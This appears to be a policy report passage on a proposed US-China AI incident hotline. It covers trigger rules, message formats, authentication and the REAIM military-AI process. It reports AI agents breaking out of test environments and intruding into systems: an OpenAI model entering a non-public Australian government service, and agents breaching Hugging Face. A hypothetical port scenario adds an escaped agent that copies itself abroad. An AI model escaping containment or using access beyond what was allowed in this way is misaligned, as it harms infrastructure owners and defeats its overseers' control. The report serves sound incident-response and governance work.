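It is also unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, with trade, energy and Iran also on the agenda. China's account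 describes no specific safety mechanism.

By early December, neither government appeared to have reported a separate session of officials. They may have held one without announcing it, or missed the deadline. Or they may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. That would satisfy the wording of both texts, but it would leave little time for comparing test methods.

The US-Soviet hotline carried its first message ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement, while the US-China channel still had no publicly known operator ten weeks after the September announcements. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 1963 negotiators had chosen the cable route and the machines before signing. But it suggests that the delay has little to do with technology, because the US and China already have telephones and email and need only decide who will answer and what those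 people may say.

### Why both governments wanted a channel

A series of accidents made AI failures harder to dismiss as science fiction. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. According to CCTV, the company did not notice the intrusion until August and informed Australia by email on 10 September, nearly three months after it happened. Australia, a close American ally, had no reason to suspect a US attack. If the service had been Chinese, such a late explanation would have been much harder to believe.

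The Huxiu commentary cites two counts that suggest such cases are becoming more common. Stanford University's annual AI report recorded 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, 55 per cent more than the year before. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Counts like these also rise when more people use AI agents and when reporters look harder for failures. They therefore don't show that any given system has become less safe, but they would still alarm an official worried about the total number of foreign incidents.

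Either country could now be the source of a serious AI incident. In Stanford's 2026 report, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the best American one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. With that gap, people would prefer the American model's answer about 55 per cent of the time. These ratings are a poor measure of a model's ability to break into networks, and American companies still have the strongest models, but China's are good enough that the US government would want a warning if one escaped.

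American companies encouraged the talks. Chris Lehane, who oversees global policy at OpenAI, said the company had discussed something like a "red telephone" between the two countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require the United States and China to cooperate. At first, neither government welcomed warnings about the dangers of AI. Trump called fears about human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, and Chinese state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help America win, according to ChinaTechNews. The tone had softened by the time Xi arrived in Washington.

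The two governments also wanted to talk for different reasons. Bessent presents the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For China, it is also part of the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the presidents agreed to build in May. A channel can serve both purposes while relations are good, but if Beijing values it mainly as a sign of good relations, Beijing may stop answering when relations sour, as it has with military lines.

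A channel was probably also the easiest thing to agree on, because it doesn't require any company to delay a model or any government to admit inspectors. That suited both Trump, who did not want new guardrails, and Chinese officials, who were wary of accepting American limits on what their companies could build.

### Chips, distillation and containment

The trade negotiators tried to keep their governments' worst technology dispute, over export controls on chips, out of the channel. According to Huxiu, Greer said before the New York talks that the controls were not on the agenda. This was an improvement on Geneva, where the Chinese delegation had wanted to discuss little else. But on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data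 centres.

On the same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form "closed and exclusive" circles (China News Service, 2026). She added that China and the United States were still in contact about the coming summit. It is mildly encouraging that neither government seems to have considered cancelling the AI talks over these disputes.

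Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is a more direct problem for an incident channel. On 8 September, 12 days before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy American models. Beijing responded but still took part in the talks. The dispute could make both sides reluctant to share details when a model fails. An American company might fear that a full description of its model's behaviour would help a competitor copy it, while a Chinese company might fear that its report would be used as evidence of distillation.

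Bessent, the American official most closely associated with the channel, has also argued that the United States must stay ahead in AI because that is its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says cyberattackers are using. If he is right, Washington has good reason to want warnings from Beijing. But Chinese officials may take the same remark to mean that any incident they report will be used to argue for more restrictions.

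Many of them already suspect this. Kimmel cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports with the United States, but only if the arrangement is reciprocal. She warned in May that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats. A channel can meet her condition fairly easily, because both governments can have the same duty to warn. This would be harder if the channel grew into a system for reviewing models by American standards.

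The two governments also disagree about how a bilateral channel fits into global AI governance. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while China recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the new channel reflected the American preference for limited warnings between particular states, and whether China was changing its position. He answered that the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik. The two positions are compatible for now, because a bilateral channel doesn't prevent negotiations at the UN. China may still want to extend the arrangement to other countries, which Trump could regard as the beginning of global regulation.

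Xi's September 2015 summit with Barack Obama in Washington is a discouraging precedent. The two presidents agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking. Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The presidents also promised a hotline for problems in cybercrime investigations, but the regular talks built around it lapsed after 2017. The AI channel has one advantage over the promise on theft, because a warning that an agent has escaped can be useful even if the two governments never agree about why it escaped.

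### Thirteen experts and twelve topics

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups which AI topics a US-China government dialogue could usefully take up. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the second was six people from Track II talks or AI safety work. Each person scored 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress) and on value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

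The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II and safety experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the problems more urgent.

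Kimmel rated four topics highest on feasibility and value combined: AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Kimmel suggests starting with the first three because experts can discuss them at a technical level and the governments' interests mostly align. This focus resembles the purpose Bessent had described in May. Kimmel also recommends that the governments discuss incidents they have observed and what they learned from them, which could keep the dialogue going between emergencies.

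Thirteen people are too few for a precise ranking. In a group of seven officials, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points on a five-point scale, which could change the order of two topics. Kimmel also does not explain how the scores became percentages.

The respondents were not a random sample either. Kimmel chose the officials from professional contacts and found the other experts through contacts and referrals. No former Chinese officials took part, so the feasibility scores are mostly one side's guess about what both sides would accept. The gap between the groups is still believable, because people who have sat through failed negotiations have reason to expect more failures, and people who volunteer for unofficial talks probably began with some hope that talks help. Neither group was rating the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up later that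 month.

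## How an AI incident notification would work

Washington and Beijing have not said who will answer the channel they agreed to set up in September 2026, or what a message on it should contain. Researchers in both countries had already proposed designs. The designs have much in common, but they differ on whether the military should be involved and how much needs to be in place before the first message is sent.

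### A list of names, a message line or a standing dialogue

Xiao proposes the simplest design, which begins with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Two governments could exchange such a list in a week. But she wants the eventual system to cover major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Vulnerabilities fit least well, because an unexploited flaw is not yet an incident and a spy agency may prefer to keep it secret.

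Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose a formal channel used only to share factual, technical information about incidents. Nobody would use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. Participation would be voluntary, and officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working.

Three planned tiers would govern when the two sides use the channel and how it operates each time. The preview of the design does not define the tiers, but it draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The Forum's slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuous, multidirectional exchange for learning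 and prevention, incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and incident response as the work of dealing with the event. If the tiers follow the same lines, officials might swap lessons every month, send a notice when a serious incident happens, and put their engineers in direct contact when both countries have to contain it.

Godek and Elmgren, also writing for IAPS, want governments to hold a standing dialogue in which they agree on definitions, routinely share information, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee specialist subgroups, and the governments would introduce the structure in phases. Because this design covers more than notification, it would take longer to build but is more likely to produce a notification form that both sides understand.

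The proposed AI dialogue is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, whose meetings China cancelled after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. A message line that depended on the dialogue could be lost in the same way. It would be safer to use the dialogue to write the procedures but have duty officers keep the line running when ministers stop meeting, much as Russia kept announcing missile launches after it suspended New START.

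### Who would sit at each end

Elmgren and Koh propose housing the channel in civilian agencies because they think military institutions are more exposed to political shocks. Godek and Elmgren propose both military and non-military subgroups, each with technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. They would also adapt existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world. Ruhl would cover both civilian and military systems, either with one hotline or with an explicit agreement to discuss AI on existing lines.

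The history of hotlines only modestly supports the civilian option, because in 2022 China suspended civilian cooperation as well as military talks. A civilian host also lacks information about military activity. If B asks whether A's navy had anything to do with the port, an official at a standards agency cannot answer.

Elmgren helped write both IAPS proposals, so they are probably meant to work together. The civilian line could take the first message about any AI incident, and a military subgroup could handle those involving drones and other weapons, with a written rule for passing cases between them.

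Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, run the American end with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the government's main point of contact with frontier developers and tests their models. A diplomat could direct a small centre, with a deputy from CAISI. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator oversees security assessments of AI models before release and has better access to political leaders. It could also lead, which would put the technical staff closer to the channel.

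None of these agencies is an ideal host. According to Asia Society, CAISI has no power to regulate, and its agreements with the big American developers are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days. The National Security Agency has more influence and plenty of expertise, but a Chinese official would hesitate to send a damaged port's computer logs to an organisation that breaks into Chinese networks. The Treasury has led the talks, but with a small staff. The Energy Department's laboratories, which have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, could advise if an incident involved weapons knowledge. Asia Society finds that no Chinese agency has clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models. A Chinese duty officer might therefore reach the right ministry quickly but find nobody there who could interpret the message.

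### What to settle before the first message

The trigger, the rule for when to send a notice, is hard to write because officials must apply it before they know much. Elmgren and Koh propose covering events that endanger people or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. This clearly excludes trivial faults, but officials could easily disagree about what counts as large-scale.

A short, undated paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, sets numerical thresholds instead. A government would report an incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Officials could eventually check these figures. But $200,000 is so low that a faulty software update at a medium-sized company might qualify, and duty officers who receive dozens of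 such notices will stop reading them carefully. The rule would also not cover a model that had escaped but not yet caused damage.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a category for the escaped model. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm and an AI hazard as one that plausibly could. The paper's concept of harm is too broad for an urgent channel because it includes breaches of intellectual property rights, such as a chatbot reproducing a copyrighted novel.

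Rival states would do better to base the trigger for a notification on what a duty officer can find out in the first hour. Any one of three facts could be enough: nobody can stop the AI system, it has entered critical infrastructure in the other country, or the other government could mistake its behaviour for an attack. Chinese officials already work with rules of this kind. China's regulation on cyber incidents has four tiers of severity, and PwC's *The Next Move* explains that an incident falls into a tier if it meets any one of that tier's thresholds. The regulation covers malfunctions and software defects as well as attacks, so an operator can report an incident before knowing its cause.

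The OECD's severity scale has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. China is not a member of the OECD and would probably prefer to keep its own four tiers. The two scales could coexist if the governments agreed on what response each level requires. For example, a notice at the lowest level might wait until morning, one in the middle would go to an engineer even at night, and one at the top would go to a minister.

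Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible questions about an incident and reduced them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. These seven are better suited to a public database that accepts reports from anyone than to an emergency. A reporter must supply a title and supporting material but may leave out the date, the country and the name of the AI system. The table compares the framework with what B would need to send on the night its port failed.

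| Field | In the OECD framework | B's first notice |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | Mandatory | Cranes and cargo records are failing |
| Severity | Mandatory | Serious incident, still spreading |
| How AI is involved | Mandatory | Suspected autonomous agent |
| Start time | Date only, optional | 22:40 on Wednesday |
| Model and developer | Optional | Unknown; traffic comes from servers in A |
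| Action taken so far | Optional | Port disconnected from the power company |
| Whether anyone can stop it | No separate field | B cannot |
| What the other side should do | No field | Find the operator and stop the agent |
| Time of the next message | No field | 00:30 |

"Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer, or officials will delay the notice while they look for a better one. The undated proposal asks for a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. B could not supply one for an agent it had never seen, and A might take days to clear one for release. The proposal also includes a field for containment status, which is much more useful in the first hours of an incident.

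The two sides also need a way to authenticate messages, because an intruder or a well-equipped AI agent could forge a reassuring note from A. The Moscow hotline is a good precedent. Each government made random key tapes for encrypting its own messages and delivered them to the other through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret cipher machines. A modern channel could use digital signatures and a call back to a number agreed in person. These checks would prove that A's duty office sent the message, but not that the message is true.

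The governments should set separate deadlines for acknowledging a notice and answering it. A duty officer can acknowledge one in five minutes without instructions. Gathering the first facts might take an hour, and a reply sent on time would be useful even if it said only that the search was continuing. The undated proposal allows 48 hours for the first report, which is long enough for B to retaliate and for A to retaliate in turn.

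### The port, with a channel

Suppose A and B had agreed on all this a year earlier. B's duty officer sends the notice at 23:20 on Wednesday, with the model and developer marked unknown. A's duty officer acknowledges it at 23:25 and calls the company that rents out the servers. The company's customer is an AI developer that gave A's government an emergency number when the channel opened. The developer's on-call engineer says the agent is in a sealed test environment and could not possibly be in a port, but the duty officer asks the engineer to check.

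At 00:30 A tells B that the servers belong to a commercial customer, that the cause is still unknown, and that B should not disable the whole server group because other services depend on it. A does not mention that one of those services is the navy's supply system. B's officials may well wonder what A is protecting, but A also offers to cut off the customer's connection itself, and does so ten minutes later. The traffic falls by about two-thirds. The rest comes from a copy of the agent on servers in a third country.

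By 01:15 the engineer has found that the agent is missing and has supplied a list of addresses to block. B blocks them and the attack on the port stops. A's foreign ministry contacts the third country through an embassy, because the two-way channel does not include that country's officials.

B's leaders still don't know whether anyone in A intended this. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of their channel. That stops the duty officers from quarrelling, but it leaves B's most dangerous question unanswered. B's defence minister therefore uses the military line to ask about the naval exercise. A's navy replies that the exercise has no connection with the port and that it will move its ships 30 miles further out until morning, which B can confirm by radar.

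Three weeks later, officials and engineers from both sides hold a joint review. They compare their records minute by minute. A explains how the agent got out, and B hands over the port's logs after removing details of the port's defences. Lawyers argue about compensation separately. The reviewers find that the engineer's disbelief caused a 40-minute delay, and they add a line to the procedure asking developers to check where an agent is before saying that it is where it should be.

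The outcome of this story depends heavily on the developer answering that emergency number. If the developer had not answered, A could have disconnected the rented servers but would not have known about the copy, and B would have seen the attack continue after A had promised to stop it.

### Nine days in July

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long the same steps took without any such arrangement. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intruder and ended the attack two days later, Tom's Hardware reported. Hugging Face told the police and, on 16 July, the public, but it still did not know whose agent was responsible.

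OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. The next day it connected the activity with the breach and informed Hugging Face, and on 21 July it announced the incident. The victim had known about the attack for more than a week before the developer did. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, said the intruder was searching cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell. This was the company's one clue to the motive, and it was consistent with a model trying to pass a cybersecurity test but did not rule out espionage.

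Whether the breach would have met a trigger depends on the wording. The OECD's public monitor, in *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), labelled it an incident because it had harmed property and an organisation's assets. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, it was certainly a discrete event involving unexpected behaviour, but it would be hard to call it "large-scale" because one company contained it with outside specialists. It would probably have met the $200,000 test once the costs were known. The three-fact trigger would not have required a message to Beijing, because both companies are American, no foreign infrastructure was involved, and the attack was over by the time OpenAI knew what had happened. If the agent had entered a Chinese company's servers instead, two of the three facts would have applied.

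The breach also shows why a reporting deadline should run from discovery rather than from the start of the incident. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI's dates allow for 8 July or 11 July. A 48-hour limit that ran from the start would have expired by 13 July at the latest, and OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July. If the limit had run from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, its announcement the next day would have been on time. But a deadline that runs from discovery gives a careless developer longer to report than a watchful one, so governments also need rules on monitoring.

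A channel might have shortened the search, because CAISI has agreements with five large American developers and could have asked each of them on 13 July whether an agent was missing. But it may not have saved much time. Hugging Face asked the whole industry more or less the same question in a public statement on 16 July, and OpenAI still needed four days to work out the answer.

Xiao thinks the episode demonstrates the importance of international cooperation, because Hugging Face used a Chinese model in its response. But Hugging Face only had to download the model, and nobody in China had to answer a call or trust an American. The episode is therefore better evidence for the usefulness of open-weight models than for diplomacy. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which also calls for an "AI red phone", suggested a more practical use of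 the case. American officials could open the September talks with a technical briefing on the breach and take questions from the Chinese. This would have been a rehearsal for a joint review, using an incident that had not harmed China.

### What an unverified message is worth

When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He had little reason to suspect OpenAI of attacking his company on purpose. Rival states are much more suspicious of each other. An official who took part in unofficial US-China talks told DefenseScoop (2024) that states would typically assume a military AI incident was intentional, unless the country responsible had already done enough work on safety and transparency to prove otherwise.

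A notice may be worth having even though a guilty state can send a false excuse, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that of 100 incidents like the one at the port, 30 are deliberate attacks and 70 are accidents, and that innocent states send a notice 90 per cent of the time and guilty states 40 per cent of the time.

B would then receive 63 honest notices (90 per cent of 70) and 12 false ones (40 per cent of 30). A notice would therefore lower the chance of a deliberate attack from 30 per cent to 16 per cent (12 of 75). Silence would be more informative, raising the chance to 72 per cent (18 of 25), because B would hear nothing in 7 of the accidents and 18 of the attacks.

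The result depends on innocent states sending notices more often than attackers do. If attackers also sent notices 90 per cent of the time, 27 of every 90 notices would be false, and the chance of an attack would stay at 30 per cent whether or not A sent a notice. Attackers would have a strong reason to send more notices once they saw that notices worked.

How suspicious B already is matters just as much. If B's leaders thought an attack 70 per cent likely, perhaps because A's fleet was offshore, the original notice would lower their estimate only to about 51 per cent, and few governments would stand down their forces at that level of risk.

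Details that B can test make a notice harder to fake. In the first case, a notice brought the estimated chance of a deliberate attack down to 16 per cent. If 80 per cent of innocent senders can supply a list of addresses that stops the agent, and only 20 per cent of guilty ones are willing to, then that chance falls to between 4 and 5 per cent when B tries the list and it works. An attacker could still send a working list after achieving what it wanted, but it would have to give up the rest of the attack.

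B can also read a notice without accepting it. It may keep its forces on alert, demand compensation and check the story later. If a state were caught lying, others would have little reason to believe its next notice, even an honest one about an accident it badly wanted to explain. This risk is a much stronger deterrent to a government that expects to need the channel again than to one that is about to start a war.

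### Giving away secrets

A notice can reveal what a country's AI can do. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research system similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A prompt and complete notice to a rival would have disclosed that such a model existed and could break into a well-defended company. The victim also takes a risk, because when B reports which of its port systems have failed, A's navy learns which ones are fragile.

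A carefully designed form can limit how much sensitive information a notice reveals. B needs to know how the agent behaves, whether it is still running and how to block it, but not the model's name, size or training methods. OpenAI later published far more about its own incident than a notice would require, so companies evidently don't regard all such information as secret. Disclosure is riskier for military systems, because a navy that explains how to recognise a malfunctioning drone also reveals how to recognise drones of that type. For this reason, Elmgren and Koh's restriction to shared, mostly civilian risks makes good sense, even though it leaves out some of the most dangerous cases.

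### Companies that know first

CNAS (2025) found that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI, so a government's notification may repeat the developer's mistakes or excuses. The company will also consider its legal risk. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, and an executive who expects the same may want lawyers to check every sentence before the company shares it.

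*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, as American nuclear plants and airlines do. The undated US-China proposal would keep reports confidential and free of penalties. Confidentiality would encourage candour, but complete immunity goes too far because it could protect a developer that had ignored warnings for months. A narrower rule that only barred prosecutors from using the emergency notice itself as evidence would preserve most of the incentive to report.

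Companies could also warn each other directly. Before the September talks, Washington suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Engineers would understand each other faster than diplomats would. But a laboratory in state A cannot tell state B what A's navy is doing, and B's generals would be unwise to rely on its account.

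### Governments that hear too late

A government can notify another state of an AI incident only if someone has told it about the incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the European Union had made reporting of incidents with general-purpose AI mandatory by July 2025. American states have since begun to introduce their own requirements. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's files, and New York gives developers about 72 hours to report. A developer in New York could therefore obey the law and still not tell the authorities about B's port until Saturday night. The report would also go to state authorities, who have no channel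 for contacting a foreign government.

China's reporting duties are older, but some of them address a different problem. Its rules for generative AI require companies to inform the authorities promptly when they find illegal content or misuse, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). An agent could leave its test environment without producing illegal content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) concludes that China's preparations for AI emergencies remain underdeveloped despite its reporting rules.

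Public disclosure is weaker in China than in the United States. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. That is weak evidence of what Chinese companies tell their regulators in private, which matters more for a government channel.

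Weak reporting at home also makes a country's silence harder to interpret. In the earlier example, suppose that innocent states send a notice only half the time because they often don't know that anything has happened. B would then learn almost nothing from either a notice or silence, because a notice would lower B's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 30 to about 26 per cent, and silence would raise it only to 34 per cent.

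Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start on the channel now, because setting one up takes time and waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. The Hugging Face case supports them in one respect, because the victim noticed first, and a victim can send a notice without relying on the other country's reporting laws. A's duty officer may learn about the missing agent from B, and can then call developers with the time of the attack and the server addresses.

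## The REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration

A navy can explain a drone's strange behaviour to a rival only if it has tested the drone, kept records and trained the crew. Since 2023 dozens of governments have made non-binding promises to take these steps, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) or by endorsing a declaration that the United States drafted.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

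In 2021 the Dutch parliament called on its government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The government's response included a conference in The Hague two years later, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). Officials met there with companies, academics and campaigners, and many of the governments endorsed a Call to Action, a general text about safeguards, human oversight and sharing lessons. Two more summits have followed.

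| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 58 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Absent |

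The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an expert commission that the Dutch foreign ministry set up. The 2026 total comes from the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Accounts differ on whether China endorsed the 2023 text in The Hague. According to Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), China endorsed neither of the earlier texts. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that China endorsed the first. RSIS is almost certainly right, since Reuters itself reported in 2023 that China had signed.

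Representatives of 96 governments attended the Seoul summit, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that China sent a delegation but did not endorse the summit's document, mainly because of a passage on nuclear weapons. The passage, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, follows the Pentagon's 2022 policy in requiring human control over the steps that inform and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. China accepted the Lima statement two months later, and that statement's narrower wording may well explain why.

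The organisers postponed the third summit, in A Coruña, from September 2025 to February 2026, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Only 35 of the 85 governments there signed the joint statement on the day, and ten more have signed since. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries wary of joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that other countries disliked endorsing more concrete policies.

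The third text has no sentence on nuclear weapons, but China still did not sign it. China therefore probably had objections beyond the one it raised in Seoul, unless it saw little point in signing a document that the United States had rejected.

### What the Declaration commits states to

The United States announced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, on the last day of the summit in The Hague. The final version, from November 2023, has ten measures. They apply to weapons, to software that advises commanders, and even to payroll systems. The main ones are these:

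- States take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they will use military AI lawfully.
- Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences.
- The people who use a system, or approve its use, learn what it can and cannot do, so that they don't simply accept whatever it recommends.
- Each system has a well-defined use, and testers check it rigorously for that use throughout its life.
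- States can detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains the declaration's wording line by line. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. Their commentary shows that a rival would learn little from a state's compliance. One measure requires that defence personnel be able to audit how engineers built a system, but it covers only the state's own personnel. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

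The first version of the Declaration, in February 2023, included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons in much the same words that China later refused in Seoul. The drafters removed the promise before November, but China still did not join. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that month that 45 countries had joined the United States, with China "notably absent".

Support for the Political Declaration grew quickly among US partners and some less obvious countries. The declaration had 47 endorsers by late November 2023 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and close to 60 by the following October (DefenseScoop, 2024), including Libya and the Dominican Republic (CNAS, 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*).

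In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries to discuss how to implement the measures (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)). They set up three working groups (Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024)). The United States and Bahrain led the group on testing, defined uses and safeguards, Canada and Portugal led the one on training and documentation, and Austria led the one on legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. Unlike the REAIM summits, these meetings were private and only for governments, so officials could admit to problems they would not discuss in front of campaigners or arms companies.

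A second full meeting was due in 2025, but work on the Declaration stopped after the Trump administration took office that January. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) describes this as a pause, and Washington doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn. But in its AI Action Plan, the administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*). In its fact sheet on the June 2026 national security memorandum, the White House still holds commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use AI. So the administration has kept some of the practices the Declaration describes but lost interest in persuading others to adopt them.

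### From a principle to a purchase

Suppose a small navy wants a crewless patrol boat that picks out suspicious vessels. Nobody on its staff can test the software, so the navy relies on the maker's brochure, which describes it favorably.

States that follow REAIM (2026), the text from A Coruña, write testing requirements into their procurement rules and link each system to the uses for which testers have approved it. The navy's contract could then require the maker to show how often the boat mistakes a fishing vessel for a smuggler at night or in heavy rain. If the boat was tested only in the Baltic, an officer who sends it to the Gulf of Guinea will know that nobody has checked how it behaves there. Crews would also train before using the boat in operations.

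A country with few AI specialists needs test methods from others as much as it needs principles. The Pentagon had put a Responsible AI Toolkit online, and its chief designer, Matthew Kuan Johnson, took delegates through it at the 2024 meeting. A defence ministry without an AI department can adapt such a toolkit much more cheaply than it can write its own. Useful experience also comes from outside Washington. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that Ukraine had learned things about AI in combat that others could use. The REAIM process has its own regional consultations, and UNIDIR (2026) has advised successive host governments.

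Contracts can also spread a practice further than diplomacy does. Once a company has produced test records for the Dutch navy, it can give them to Ghana's navy at little extra cost. Much of the world's AI technology is American, so European buyers could hold American suppliers to these standards even while the US government stays away from the summits.

Parts of the A Coruña text bear directly on incidents between states. It says armed forces should keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents internally. It also says each government should name a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", who would also help with international cooperation. An officer with that job and access to the logs is roughly who a foreign duty officer would need to reach after a drone acted unexpectedly. But on contact between rivals, the text only suggests "considering crisis-communication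 arrangements". The United States and China, neither of which had signed the text, agreed seven months later to set up an AI incident channel.

### The commission's advice

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on REAIM at the first summit, and Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The 17 other commissioners included Michael Horowitz, Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulated nuclear crises between language models, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI scientist. In September 2025 they made five core recommendations:

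- Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- Agree, "at a legally binding level", that people will keep control of the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with serious training and testing to support them.
- Set up a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society, perhaps starting from a yearly REAIM meeting.
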